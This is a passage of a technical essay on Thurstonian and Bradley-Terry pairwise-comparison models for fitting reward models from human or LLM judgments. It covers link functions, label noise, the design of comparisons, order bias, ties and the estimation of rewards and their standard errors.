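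The models' predictions also differ more when there are more options. Suppose A beats each of several equally good rivals 90 per cent of the time. Both models can reproduce all the pairwise shares. When a judge chooses the best of A and two rivals, the Gaussian model predicts that she picks A 83 per cent of the time and the logistic model 82 per cent. When A has nine rivals, the predictions are 61 and 50 per cent. The logistic model's Gumbel noise has a longer upper tail, so at least one of the nine is more likely to get a very high draw. About 200 choices from ten options would be enough to distinguish the models, whereas the chain would require thousands of comparisons. An experimenter who cares about the shape of the noise should therefore ask people to pick the best of many options.

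Yellott also found a property that distinguishes Gumbel noise. If someone can take one drink from k identical cups of coffee, k of tea and k of milk, it seems reasonable that her chance of taking coffee shouldn't depend on k. Among models with independent noise of the same type on every object, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. With Gaussian noise, the favourite's chance of being chosen rises with k. An option that wins 76 per cent of one-against-one comparisons wins about 80 per cent with two copies of each option, and about 89 per cent with ten.

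The assumption that each cup has its own independent noise is hard to defend. Identical cups would share their noise, as the two nearly identical emails to the landlord mostly did, and then k would not matter in either model. The assumption also causes trouble when a chatbot produces five near-copies of one answer and a single alternative, because independent noise gives the near-copies five chances of a high draw, when the judge actually likes them all or dislikes them all.

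### What one wrong label does

In training, the curves differ most on pairs that the fitted model gets badly wrong. If u is the standardised margin in favour of the option the judge chose, then for one comparison the Gaussian loss is −log Φ(u) and the logistic loss, in the same units, is log(1 + exp(−1.702u)). The gradient measures how strongly the comparison pushes the margin up.

| u | Gaussian loss | Logistic loss | Gaussian gradient | Logistic gradient |
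|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| −3 | 6.6 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| −6 | 20.7 | 10.2 | 6.2 | 1.7 |

When u is far below zero, Φ(u) shrinks roughly like exp(−u²/2), so the Gaussian loss grows quadratically and its gradient keeps rising in magnitude. The logistic probability shrinks like exp(1.702u), so its loss grows linearly and its gradient never exceeds 1.702 in magnitude. If the noise is Gaussian, the steep loss is correct, because a choice at u = −6 should happen about once in a billion comparisons and an error in the rewards is a far more likely explanation. But annotators also produce such choices by clicking the wrong button, which happens much more often than once in a billion comparisons.

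Suppose a reward model has a single adjustable weight, w, on factual accuracy, so that an answer with x fewer errors than another has a reward higher by wx. Judges compare 100 pairs in which one answer has one error fewer, and choose the more accurate answer 84 times. With s = 1, the Gaussian fit gives w = 0.99 and the logistic fit gives 0.97 in the same units. Both predict the observed 84 per cent. If one more comparison is added, in which a judge mistakenly chooses an answer with six more errors than the other, the Gaussian weight drops to 0.55 and its prediction for the original pairs falls to 71 per cent. The logistic weight drops to 0.74 and its prediction falls to 78 per cent.

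One wrong label in 101 badly damages both fits, but the Gaussian one much more. The damage would be smaller in practice, because a real dataset contains many easy pairs with correct labels and a network has many weights. A network can also fit one wrong label by memorising that answer, which leaves its other rewards mostly intact.

The Gaussian loss can also fail for numerical reasons. Software often computes Φ(u) as (1 + erf(u/√2))/2. In single precision, this rounds to zero at u = −6, and the loss becomes infinite. Using a library function to compute log Φ(u) directly avoids the problem.

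### Lapses

The usual remedy is to assume that the judge sometimes answers at random whatever the rewards. Christiano and colleagues, who trained agents from comparisons of short clips of behaviour in 2017, assumed that this happened 10 per cent of the time. The Gaussian model becomes

P(A over B) = 0.9Φ(u) + 0.05.

The 0.05 comes from random answers, which favour A half the time. The probability now ranges from 0.05 to 0.95, so the loss on a single comparison is at most 3.0, the negative logarithm of 0.05. The gradient peaks at 1.1 near u = −1.2, then falls to 0.08 at u = −3 and practically zero at u = −6.

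In the accuracy example, a fit with this lapse term gives w = 1.16 for the first 100 comparisons, and adding the mislabelled pair leaves it at 1.16. The weight is higher than before because lapses now account for some of the 16 unexpected choices. If the judge never lapses, w is too large. A lapse rate fixed at 10 per cent also can't reproduce any choice share above 95 per cent, so if judges prefer an answer 99 per cent of the time, its fitted reward grows without limit. Very easy comparisons help to set the rate, since a judge who picks the wrong answer on 2 per cent of them probably lapses about 4 per cent of the time.

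A small gradient on badly misranked pairs is also a drawback when the label is right and the reward model is wrong, because the lapse term then keeps the model from learning much from its worst mistakes. This is mostly harmless at the start of training, when the rewards are close together and u is near zero. It matters more when a developer continues training a confident model on new judgments that contradict it.

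Label smoothing looks similar but behaves differently. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* lists a version for language models that Mitchell proposed in 2023, whose loss is a weighted average of the losses for the recorded label and its opposite. With a weight of 5 per cent on the opposite label, the logistic gradient at u = −6 falls only from 1.70 to 1.62, so a wrong label has almost as much influence as before. Smoothing mainly affects pairs the model gets right, where the loss starts rising again once the predicted probability passes 95 per cent.

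Lapses also make it harder to tell which curve describes people better. With suitably spaced rewards, a judge with Gaussian noise who answers at random 1.6 per cent of the time would produce shares of 90, 90 and 98.8 per cent in the chain, the same shares that the logistic model predicts without lapses. An experimenter who ran all 7,000 comparisons and found 98.8 per cent would still not know whether the noise was logistic or Gaussian with occasional lapses. Once a model includes a lapse rate of 10 per cent, the choice of curve hardly affects the tails. At u = 4 the worse option wins 5.0 per cent of the time with the Gaussian curve and 5.1 per cent with the logistic.

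### If only the order matters

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order and doesn't need accurate choice probabilities. Suppose a chatbot writes sixteen answers to a question, and the developer shows the user the one with the highest reward. Any transformation that keeps the rewards in the same order, such as doubling or cubing them, leads to the same answer. Sun and colleagues call correct ordering "order consistency" and say it is enough for selecting among sampled answers and for contextual bandits, in which a system picks one action for each situation it meets.

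They assume only that annotators are more likely to label a pair correctly when the true difference in reward is larger, which holds for both the Gaussian and logistic models. They prove that a model that predicts the labels well enough also recovers most of the true order. As an alternative to Bradley-Terry, they propose an ordinary classifier that takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it was chosen or rejected. The classifier's score on the logit scale (the logarithm of the odds) serves as the reward. They compare this classifier with the Bradley-Terry model in more than 12,000 training runs, using six language models and two datasets.

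The argument is right about selection, but the proof requires very clean labels. With one choice of its constants, the reward model must predict 99.5 per cent of the labels, and annotators must be right more than 97 per cent of the time on nearly every pair. The most the bound can then guarantee is that the model orders about 70 per cent of pairs correctly. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, annotators label only 67.5 per cent of pairs correctly, and no reward model could predict 99.5 per cent of their labels.

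Even when only the order of the scores matters, the choice of link can matter because it can change that order. Suppose A beats B 90 per cent of the time, B beats C 90 per cent of the time, and D beats C 99 per cent of the time, but nobody has compared A with D. Both models fit these three shares perfectly, but they rank A and D differently. The Gaussian model puts A 2.56 above C and D 2.33 above C, so A is the best answer. The logistic model puts A 4.39 above C and D 4.60 above C, so D is the best answer.

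Sun and colleagues note that a typical reward-modelling dataset has only half as many comparisons as answers, because each answer appears in just one. The network therefore has to rank most pairs of answers without a direct comparison, using what the answers have in common with others. The choice of link affects how the network weighs one very lopsided result against several moderate ones. The two links will usually agree on answers that are close to each other. They are most likely to disagree about which of several very good answers is best, which is the decision required when selecting one answer from sixteen.

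### When the size of the reward matters

Many uses of a reward model depend on the size of the differences between rewards as well as their order. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* starts from the RLHF objective, in which the language model maximises its average reward minus a penalty, with strength λ, for moving away from its starting point. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, their rewards differ by 1, and λ is 0.5. The better answer's odds become exp(2), or 7.4 to 1, so the trained model gives it 88 per cent of the time. If the developer replaces the Gaussian rewards with logistic ones and keeps the same λ, the difference becomes 1.7 and the share rises to 97 per cent. The order hasn't changed, but the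 penalty is now weaker relative to the rewards. Multiplying λ by 1.7 as well would restore the original behaviour.

Rescaling λ can't correct a change in the relative sizes of the rewards. Suppose a chatbot can either answer an ambiguous question at once or ask the user what she meant. Answering at once earns a reward of 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, while asking always earns 1. Answering at once is the better policy because it earns 1.5 on average. Taking the square root of every reward preserves their order, but answering at once then earns only 0.87 on average while asking still earns 1, so asking becomes the better policy. The same problem arises whenever a developer adds rewards over the steps of a robot's movement, subtracts a penalty for long answers, or averages over prompts.

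A comparison of the two losses on the same data has to allow for these differences in scale. At u = 0 the Gaussian gradient is 0.80, while the ordinary logistic loss, without the factor of 1.702, has a gradient of 0.5. With plain gradient descent and the same learning rate, the Gaussian model's first steps are therefore 60 per cent larger, and it might do better or worse for that reason alone. A fair test would put the margins in the same units and tune the learning rate separately for each loss. It would also run both models with and without a lapse term, since otherwise a few wrong labels could determine the result.

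For an ordinary reward model with one noise level, the logistic loss is a sensible default because it is simple to compute and less sensitive to labeling mistakes. The better reasons to use Φ include closed-form predictions when the rewards follow a Gaussian process and a separate learned variance for each answer. Thurstone's formula already allows for unequal noise variances, but the difference between two Gumbel noises of unequal width is not logistic, so the simple Bradley-Terry formula no longer applies.

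## Collecting comparisons for the fit

Both links need the same kind of data, and the simplest way to get it is to have every judge compare every pair. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) recommends this for almost any application if resources aren't a constraint. But n options make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the work grows with the square of the number of options. Thurstone collected about 45,000 judgments for nineteen crimes. With 500 options there are 124,750 pairs, and a judge who spent ten seconds on each would need more than eight weeks of full-time work to judge them all. Most experimenters therefore have to choose which pairs to show.

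### What one comparison reveals

Suppose judges compare A with B n times, and s = 1. A's share of wins varies around Φ(u) with variance Φ(u)(1 − Φ(u))/n, like the share of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. To turn the share into a margin, the analyst reads the normal curve backwards. The curve has slope φ(u) at u, so an error of 0.01 in the share becomes an error of about 0.01/φ(u) in the margin. The variance of the estimated margin is therefore about Φ(u)(1 − Φ(u))/(nφ(u)²). Statisticians call the reciprocal of this variance the information, and each comparison contributes

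I(u) = φ(u)²/(Φ(u)(1 − Φ(u))).

| u | A wins | Information per comparison | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.64 | 157 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.44 | 228 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 0.13 | 763 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.015 | about 6,900 |

A lopsided pair does little to reduce the standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate's error) because the result is nearly always the expected one. At u = 2, almost all of the information comes from the worse option's rare wins. A careless click can produce the same result, so lopsided pairs are even less informative when judges make such mistakes.

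If the noise scale s isn't 1, the information from each comparison about the reward difference is I(u)/s². Doubling s for an evenly matched pair therefore means collecting four times as many comparisons to estimate the difference with the same precision.

### Why close pairs are not enough

Asking only about close pairs, which seems to be the best choice based on the table, gives poor estimates of the distance between items that are far apart, because that distance has to be added up from many small ones. A less basic problem is that nobody knows which pairs are close until there are some results to fit.

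Suppose the best and worst answers to a question differ by 3, and an experimenter can make 1,200 comparisons. If she uses them all to compare these two answers directly, the standard error of the difference is 0.24. If she has an answer halfway between them and uses 600 comparisons on each half, the standard error falls to 0.11. But if she uses eleven answers in between, in steps of 0.25, with 100 comparisons per step, it rises to 0.44, because the errors of the twelve steps add up even though each is quite small. The most efficient step for measuring a long distance is about 1.6, where the better answer wins 94 per cent of the time, but closer pairs are better for ordering neighbouring answers.

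The compared pairs must also form a connected set, in which a chain of comparisons leads from any option to any other. If judges compare A, B and C with one another, and D, E and F with one another, but never compare across the two groups, no number of such comparisons can rank A against D.

One pair that bridges the two groups is enough in principle, but every estimated difference between the groups then includes the error in that pair's estimate. If the bridging pair is evenly matched and judges compare it ten times, no difference between the groups can have a standard error below 0.40, however much data there is within each group. The comparisons behave like an electrical network in which each compared pair is a resistor with resistance 1/(nI), and the variance of an estimated difference is the resistance between the two options. Resistances in series add up, and parallel routes reduce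 the total.

*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) represents this network as a matrix, the graph Laplacian, and proves that the estimated ranking converges to the true one if every pair keeps receiving at least some fixed share of the comparisons. With limited data, even a connected set may not give finite rewards, for instance if one group of options wins every comparison with the rest.

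### Alternating between fitting and asking

An experimenter who can fit the model while collecting data can use each fit to choose the next pairs. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does this in five steps, with a Thurstonian model that gives each option its own noise. The choices are made by language models, not people, and the options are 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty.

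1. Draw a random d-regular graph, in which every option has exactly d partners. Ask about those pairs and fit the model.
2. For each pair not yet asked about, compute the gap between the two fitted mean rewards, and add up the number of comparisons each option has had so far.
3. Keep the pairs that are in the lowest P per cent for the gap and also in the lowest Q per cent for the number of comparisons. If too few pairs qualify, raise P and Q.
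4. Pick a batch from these pairs at random, and fill any empty places with random pairs from the remainder.
5. Ask about the batch, refit the model, and go back to step 2 until the planned number of rounds is over.

The first step puts every option in the same number of comparisons, d, and a random regular graph on this many options is almost certainly connected once d is at least 3. The limit on previous comparisons stops a few options in the crowded middle of the scale from using up the query budget. Mazeika and colleagues report that a model fitted to pairs chosen this way predicts choices more accurately than one fitted to random pairs with the same number of queries.

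The rule's weakness is that it uses only the gap between mean rewards and ignores the noise. If two pairs both have a gap of 0.5, but one has s = 0.5 and the other has s = 3, the rule treats them alike, even though a comparison of the first pair carries 25 times as much information about the reward difference. The procedure also has an optional last step, which adds the model's confident predictions to the data as if they were answers and refits. These labels add no information about the choices, so anyone computing standard errors should leave them out.

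Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, used a similar set-up to check whether further training had made a language model's preferences less consistent. They collected 12,500 comparisons of 500 items, in five rounds with five partners per item, and fitted Case V with σ = 1. The comparisons cover at most a tenth of the possible pairs, though each item appears in fifty on average. Fitting rewards this way does not show whether they predict a model's behaviour outside the questionnaire.

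### Expected information gain

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) replace the percentile rules with a single score in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. Their method needs a posterior, a probability distribution over the rewards given the answers so far. They get it from a Gaussian process, but any method that gives an approximately Gaussian posterior works. For each candidate pair, the posterior gives a mean m and a variance v for the reward difference.

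The score is the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about the rewards, on average. Computing this directly would mean updating the posterior for both possible answers to every candidate pair. Houlsby and colleagues avoid this by rearranging the score into a difference between two uncertainties about the answer. The first is the uncertainty now, and the second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the true rewards were known. With s = 1, the score in bits is approximately

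h(Φ(m/√(v + 1))) − C/√(v + C²) × exp(−m²/(2(v + C²))),

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) and C = √(π ln 2/2), or about 1.04. The experimenter asks about the pair with the highest score, updates the posterior and computes the scores again. This looks only one question ahead, because finding the best whole set of questions is computationally intractable.

Suppose judges have compared A and B so often that the estimated difference in their rewards has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of only 0.1. The next answer is equally likely to favour either one, so a rule that picks the most uncertain outcome would keep choosing this pair. But another answer would reveal almost nothing about the rewards, and the score is only 0.005 bits. If the difference between C and D has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the answer is easier to guess, since C should win about 76 per cent of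 the time, but the score is 0.23 bits, roughly fifty times as high.

When v is small, the score is close to 0.72 × v × I(m). It is high when the comparison is informative and the difference is still poorly known. The two percentile rules are meant to select for these properties separately.

### When judges make mistakes

Rules that depend on a fitted model can perform poorly when the answers are noisier than the model assumes. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* tested six rules on simulated judges with Thurstonian noise, whose answers were also reversed at random 10 to 40 per cent of the time. Among the established rules, one based on information gain gave the most reliable scores. A new rule called Sort-MST ranked the options best. It keeps a running score for each option, like a chess rating, and in each round picks pairs with similar scores that together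 connect all the options.

With noisier judges, the sorting rules sometimes beat information gain, probably because mistaken answers make the predicted gains misleading. Repeated knockout tournaments did no better than random pairs. In a knockout, half the options drop out after one comparison, so the design is badly unbalanced.

Jayasinghe and colleagues also found that the best rule for choosing pairs depends on the noise. They generated choices from Thurstone's model for 5 to 25 items and fitted a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model. Choosing the pair with the most uncertain outcome gave the best rankings at low and moderate noise. At the highest noise level, choosing pairs to increase the spread of the estimates relative to their uncertainty did better. Even at that level, an item one standard deviation of ability above another won about 86 per cent of the time, so judges comparing similar chatbot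 answers could well be noisier than any the study simulated.

Rules that always choose the best-scoring pair also leave some pairs uncompared. In one simulation with 15 items and 450 comparisons, choosing the pair with the most uncertain outcome covered only 49 per cent of the 105 pairs, and the rule based on spread covered 66 per cent. Making one choice in five at random raised these figures to 72 and 81 per cent. The rankings in these simulations converged even without the random choices, so leaving pairs out did little harm. Including some random pairs is still an easy precaution, because they provide lopsided comparisons and a sample for testing the fit.

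Adaptive selection can also inflate the reliability statistics used in educational assessment, as Bramley warns in work cited by Jayasinghe and colleagues. An essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck is then compared only with highly rated essays. If it wins half of those comparisons, it keeps its high score, and it may never be compared with the ordinary essays that would have shown the score was too high.

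### How many comparisons and how many judges

Educational assessments commonly use ten comparisons per item, and Jayasinghe and colleagues cite an analysis of 101 datasets that found this roughly sufficient for reliable scores. If the total is ten times the number of items, each item appears in twenty comparisons, since every comparison involves two items. In a balanced design where the typical comparison carries information of 0.44, the standard error of a reward difference is about √(2/(20 × 0.44)) = 0.48. This is good enough for a rough ranking, but too coarse to order two essays whose rewards differ by 0.3. Fifty appearances per item would reduce the standard error to 0.30.

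For a fixed number of comparisons, new pairs are usually better than repeats because each new pair adds another connection between options. Repeats are still useful because they provide an observed choice share to compare with the model's prediction, and asking the same judge twice shows whether she chooses consistently.

Ranking a small group of texts also saves effort. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* points out that a ranking of k texts implies k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so ranking five texts gives ten. These ten are not as good as ten separate comparisons, though. If the judge forms one impression of each text, all ten results depend on the same five draws of noise, whereas ten separate comparisons would involve twenty.

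The number of judges matters because their tastes may differ. Suppose, as before, that each judge always gives the same answer and 70 per cent choose A. If 100 people judge the pair once each, A's share has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. If ten people judge it ten times each, the standard error is 14.5 points, because each person's last nine answers only repeat the first. If every judge instead had the same 70 per cent chance of choosing A each time, the two designs would be equally precise. An experimenter who doesn't know which case applies should recruit more judges and give each of them fewer comparisons.

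### Which option comes first

Judges may favour an option because of where it appears, for instance on the left or at the top. The simplest way to model this is to add a bonus b to the margin of whichever option comes first. A then wins with probability Φ(u + b) when it comes first and Φ(u − b) when it comes second.

Suppose A wins 80 per cent of the time when it comes first and 60 per cent when it comes second. These shares correspond to margins of 0.84 and 0.25, so u is their average, 0.55, and b is half their difference, 0.29. If A had always come first, the analyst would have estimated u at 0.84, more than 50 per cent too high, and could not have detected the error from the data.

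The remedy is to counterbalance, showing each pair equally often in both orders. If each pair gets only one comparison, randomising the order balances the orders on average. Either way, the analyst should record the order so that she can estimate b. Pooling the two orders without estimating b gives A a share of 70 per cent and a margin of 0.52, which is slightly too small.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) asked an automated judge about each pair in both orders, and the winner changed in 8.8 per cent of pairs in one study and 8.5 per cent in another. Repeating 493 requests in the same order changed the winner only 1.4 per cent of the time, so most of the changes probably came from the order. The average bias was 3.6 percentage points towards the second option in the first study and close to zero in the second, so the average can be small even when many pairs reverse, because the reversals cancel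 out. Scores from the two orders had a correlation of 0.98, so the order had little effect on the scale.

Other automated judges do much worse. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that one model scored either 75.8 or 29.6 on a test of instruction following, depending on the order of the answers.

Mazeika and colleagues ask a language model about each pair in both orders and add up the counts. This removes the average order bias, but a model that always picks the first option then appears to choose each option 50 per cent of the time, just as an indifferent model would. Keeping separate counts for each order distinguishes the two cases.

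The order of the pairs also matters, because judges get tired. *SIPO* (2025), which trains image generators on human preferences, gave annotators sets of 200 comparisons. It shuffled the order for each group of annotators, randomised which image appeared on which side, and allowed breaks. It also discarded annotators who picked the same side almost every time. Such annotators only add noise when the sides are randomised, but they would systematically favour one generator if its images always appeared on the same side.

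### Allowing "no difference"

A judge who can't separate two options may want to say so. The usual way to model this is with a threshold, t. She reports no difference when the noisy gap between the two perceived values is smaller than t in either direction. With s = 1,

P(A over B) = Φ(u − t) and P(B over A) = Φ(−u − t),

and the remaining probability goes to ties. With equal rewards and t = 0.2, each option wins 42 per cent of the time and 16 per cent of comparisons are ties. At u = 1 ties fall to 10 per cent.

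Any two of the three response shares are enough to find u and t. Suppose judges choose A 50 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, and report no difference in the other 20 per cent. Then u − t = 0 and −u − t = −0.52, so u and t are both 0.26. Counting each tie as half a vote for each option gives A 60 per cent and a margin of 0.25, which is nearly the same as u. Discarding the ties gives A 62.5 per cent and a margin of 0.32, which is too large.

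Half-votes work well only while the threshold is small. If the true margin is 1, the estimated margin is 0.98 when t = 0.2, 0.89 when t = 0.5 and 0.64 when t = 1. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) simulated observers who could answer "no preference", fitted the results without modelling ties, and also found that the fitted distances were too small. The paper's software has no threshold parameter, so the paper advises against offering the option.

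Forcing a choice doesn't necessarily avoid the bias. If the judge follows even a faint impression, forced choice gives exactly the shares of the ordinary model. But if she guesses at random whenever the gap is below t, the expected shares are the same as with half-votes. In that case a "no difference" answer is useful because it separates her guesses from her judgments. With equal rewards and a known threshold of 0.2, a comparison that allows ties carries information of 0.73, against 0.64 for a forced choice without guessing.

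A drawback of the "no difference" option is that judges use it differently. One may report a tie whenever she has to think, while another never reports one, and a single threshold t fits neither. A reasonable rule is to offer the option if the fitting code can estimate a threshold, preferably one per judge, and to force a choice otherwise. As Cattelan notes, extra thresholds extend the model to graded answers such as "slightly better" and "much better", so developers who collect such ratings needn't reduce them to wins and losses.

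## Fitting scores to a fixed set of options

Suppose judges compare each pair of three answers, A, B and C, 20 times. A beats B 14 times, B beats C 12 times, and A beats C 17 times. An analyst wants to estimate one reward for each answer, with s = 1, and to know how reliable each estimate is.

### Least squares

Thurstone's method first estimates a reward gap from each pair separately. A's share against B is 0.70, and the normal quantile of 0.70 (the value that a standard normal variable falls below 70 per cent of the time) is 0.524. Based on this pair alone, A's reward exceeds B's by 0.524. The other two shares, 0.60 for B over C and 0.85 for A over C, give gaps of 0.253 and 1.036.

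No set of rewards matches all three gaps exactly. A is 0.78 above C if we add the gaps from A to B and from B to C, but 1.04 above it in the direct comparison. Least squares picks the rewards whose differences have the smallest sum of squared errors from the three gaps. When judges have compared every pair, each option's reward is an average of its leads over the options. Each cell below holds the lead of the row's option over the column's.

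| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.524 | 1.036 | 0.520 |
| B | −0.524 | 0 | 0.253 | −0.090 |
| C | −1.036 | −0.253 | 0 | −0.430 |

A's row contains estimates of rA − rA, rA − rB and rA − rC, so its average is an estimate of A's reward minus the mean of all three rewards. If the rewards sum to zero, the average is an estimate of A's reward.

It is easy to average columns when you should average rows. Tsukida and Gupta define their table as above, with the row's lead over the column, but their formula for rewards that sum to zero averages the columns. A column contains the other options' leads over the option, so the formula gives every reward the opposite sign. Here it would put A at −0.520 and C at 0.430, ranking the worst answer first. Their Matlab function for least squares has the same error, but their formula for fixing the first reward at zero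 and their maximum likelihood code are correct. Layouts also differ between packages. According to R Documentation's *Thurstone Case V scaling*, the function in R's psych package takes the share of judges who chose the column's option over the row's, so a table in Tsukida and Gupta's layout also gives reversed scores there. With balanced data, checking which option has the most wins reveals the mistake.

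### Maximum likelihood

The log-likelihood of the 60 choices is

ℓ = 14 log Φ(rA − rB) + 6 log Φ(rB − rA) + 12 log Φ(rB − rC) + 8 log Φ(rC − rB) + 17 log Φ(rA − rC) + 3 log Φ(rC − rA).

To maximise it we need its slope. Take a pair with n comparisons in which the first option won w times, and let u be the margin between their rewards. Raising u changes the pair's part of ℓ at the rate

g(u) = φ(u)(w − nΦ(u))/(Φ(u)(1 − Φ(u))).

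The term w − nΦ(u) is the option's actual number of wins minus its expected number under the model. If A won more often against C than the current rewards predict, g is positive and raises A's reward relative to C's. At the maximum, these contributions sum to zero for every option.

The problem is convex, so any local maximum of ℓ is a global maximum. To see this, let λ = φ(u)/Φ(u), the slope of log Φ(u). The second derivative of log Φ(u) is then −λ(u + λ), which is negative if u + λ is positive. A standard normal variable known to be below u has mean −λ. This mean must also be below u, so −λ < u and u + λ > 0. Each term of ℓ is therefore concave in its reward difference, and their sum is concave in the rewards. Tsukida and Gupta prove the same result using the fact that convolution preserves log-concavity.

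The usual algorithm is Newton's method, or a close relative called Fisher scoring that replaces each second derivative with its expected value. That value is minus the number of comparisons times the information per comparison, which the choice of pairs already made use of. Let x stand for rA − rB and y for rB − rC, and let J be the total information in a pair's 20 comparisons. Each step solves

(J_AB + J_AC)Δx + J_AC Δy = g_AB + g_AC

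J_AC Δx + (J_BC + J_AC)Δy = g_BC + g_AC.

If all the rewards start at zero, every J is 12.73 and the pushes are 6.38 for A–B, 3.19 for B–C and 11.17 for A–C. The equations are then 25.46Δx + 12.73Δy = 17.55 and 12.73Δx + 25.46Δy = 14.36, so the first step gives x = 0.543 and y = 0.292. The second step gives 0.603 and 0.326, and the third gives 0.605 and 0.327, where the values converge. If the rewards must sum to zero, they are 0.512 for A, −0.092 for B and −0.420 for C.

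*Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* points out that Thurstone's model is the probit case of a generalised linear model, so any statistics package can fit it. The analyst gives each comparison a row with 1 in the column of the option shown first, −1 in the column of the option shown second and 0 elsewhere. She then drops one option's column, which sets that option's score to zero, and runs a probit regression on whether the first option won. If she includes an intercept, it estimates the advantage of being shown first.

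A simpler alternative, moment estimation, chooses rewards so that each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number, which is 31 for A, 18 for B and 11 for C. This gives gaps of 0.60 and 0.32, almost the same as maximum likelihood. In the Bradley-Terry model, the two methods give identical estimates. *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) proves that moment estimates for Thurstone's model become approximately normal as the number of options grows, as long as the rewards do not spread out too fast.

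### Why the two fits differ

Least squares puts A 0.611 above B and B 0.340 above C, slightly larger gaps than maximum likelihood gives. It divides the conflict of 0.26 between the direct and indirect routes from A to C equally, adding 0.086 to each of the short gaps and subtracting 0.086 from the long one. The long gap is the least certain of the three because it comes from the most lopsided pair. Its quantile has a standard error of 0.34, compared with 0.29 for A–B and 0.28 for B–C. Maximum likelihood therefore changes the long gap most, subtracting 0.104 from it and adding 0.080 and 0.074 to the short ones.

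With equal numbers of comparisons this hardly matters. Suppose instead that judges had compared A with B and B with C 200 times each, with the same shares, and A with C only 20 times. Least squares would give the same answer as before, since it uses only the shares. Maximum likelihood would give 0.542 and 0.270, close to the shares from the well-measured pairs. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* recommends maximum likelihood partly for this reason. Maximum likelihood also works without modification when some pairs have no comparisons, whereas the row average needs a full table.

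### Standard errors

The numbers that multiply Δx and Δy in the scoring step also give the standard errors. At the fitted rewards, they form a two-by-two matrix with 20.35 and 21.47 on the diagonal and 9.22 in both off-diagonal positions. Inverting this matrix gives variances of 0.0610 for x and 0.0578 for y, with a covariance of −0.0262. The gap between A and C is x + y, so its variance is 0.0610 + 0.0578 − 2 × 0.0262 = 0.0664.

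| Gap | Estimate | Standard error | 95 per cent interval | Share of wins it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.605 | 0.247 | 0.12 to 1.09 | 55% to 86% |
| B over C | 0.327 | 0.240 | −0.14 to 0.80 | 44% to 79% |
| A over C | 0.932 | 0.258 | 0.43 to 1.44 | 67% to 92% |

Sixty comparisons of three answers are enough to say that A is the best, but not to rank B and C. If we had no opinion about the rewards beforehand, A now has about a 99 per cent chance of being the best answer, and C has about a 9 per cent chance of being better than B. The data hardly constrain the distances between their rewards, so A's lead over B could be a slight preference or an overwhelming one. If B's true lead over C is 0.327, it would take about 85 comparisons of each pair, instead of 20, to have an 80 per cent chance of getting an interval for that lead that excludes zero.

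Software often prints one standard error for each option, and readers can easily make the mistake of combining these as if the estimates were independent. If C is the reference, with its reward fixed at zero, the printed errors are 0.258 for A and 0.240 for B. Combining them this way gives a standard error of 0.35 for the gap between A and B, but the correct figure is 0.247. The two estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction because both depend on how C happened to do. Cattelan suggests printing quasi-standard errors instead, which are adjusted so that they can be combined as if the estimates were independent. In her data on universities, St. Gallen leads Milan by 0.085. The quasi-standard errors give this gap a standard error of 0.043, so it is nearly two standard errors from zero. Wrongly combining the ordinary errors would give 0.062, which would put the gap only about 1.4 standard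 errors from zero.

All these formulas assume that every comparison is independent, which is doubtful when the same judge makes many of them. The bootstrap is more robust because it resamples whole judges, keeping each person's answers together. The analyst draws a new set of judges at random from the real ones, with replacement, and refits the model. She repeats this at least 500 times and takes the middle 95 per cent of the results for each reward as its interval. *A practical guide* found in simulations that these intervals have the right width on average but can be much too wide or too narrow in any one experiment with few judges. Such methods came late to Case V. *Louis Leon Thurstone in Monte Carlo* reports that the lack of them led some researchers to give up on Thurstone's analysis, and uses simulation to predict the error from the number of stimuli and observations.

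Estimation error also distorts summaries of the fitted rewards. Nutter and colleagues measure how decisive a language model's preferences are by the average distance of the predicted shares from 50 per cent, scaled so that indifference scores 0 and a fixed ranking scores 1. A judge who is indifferent between all 500 items, and gives one yes-or-no answer per comparison with 50 comparisons per item, would still score about 0.16 because the fitted rewards would differ by chance. Instead of a single choice, Nutter and colleagues record the probability the language model gives to each answer, which should remove most of this error.

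### When one option always wins

Suppose A beats C in all 20 comparisons, and the other results stay the same. A's share is 1, and the normal quantile of 1 is infinite. Least squares fails because it puts A infinitely far above C. Dropping the pair would make the calculation possible but would discard strong evidence that A is better than C.

Tsukida and Gupta recommend maximum likelihood for three or more options. They argue that a zero in the table of wins adds nothing to the likelihood, and that the other terms keep the rewards finite. They are right in this example. The A–C comparisons push the rewards for A and C apart, but B won six times against A and C won eight times against B, which keeps the gaps finite. The fitted gaps are 0.83 between A and B and 0.53 between B and C. These give A a 91 per cent chance of beating C, which implies that A's clean sweep was partly luck.

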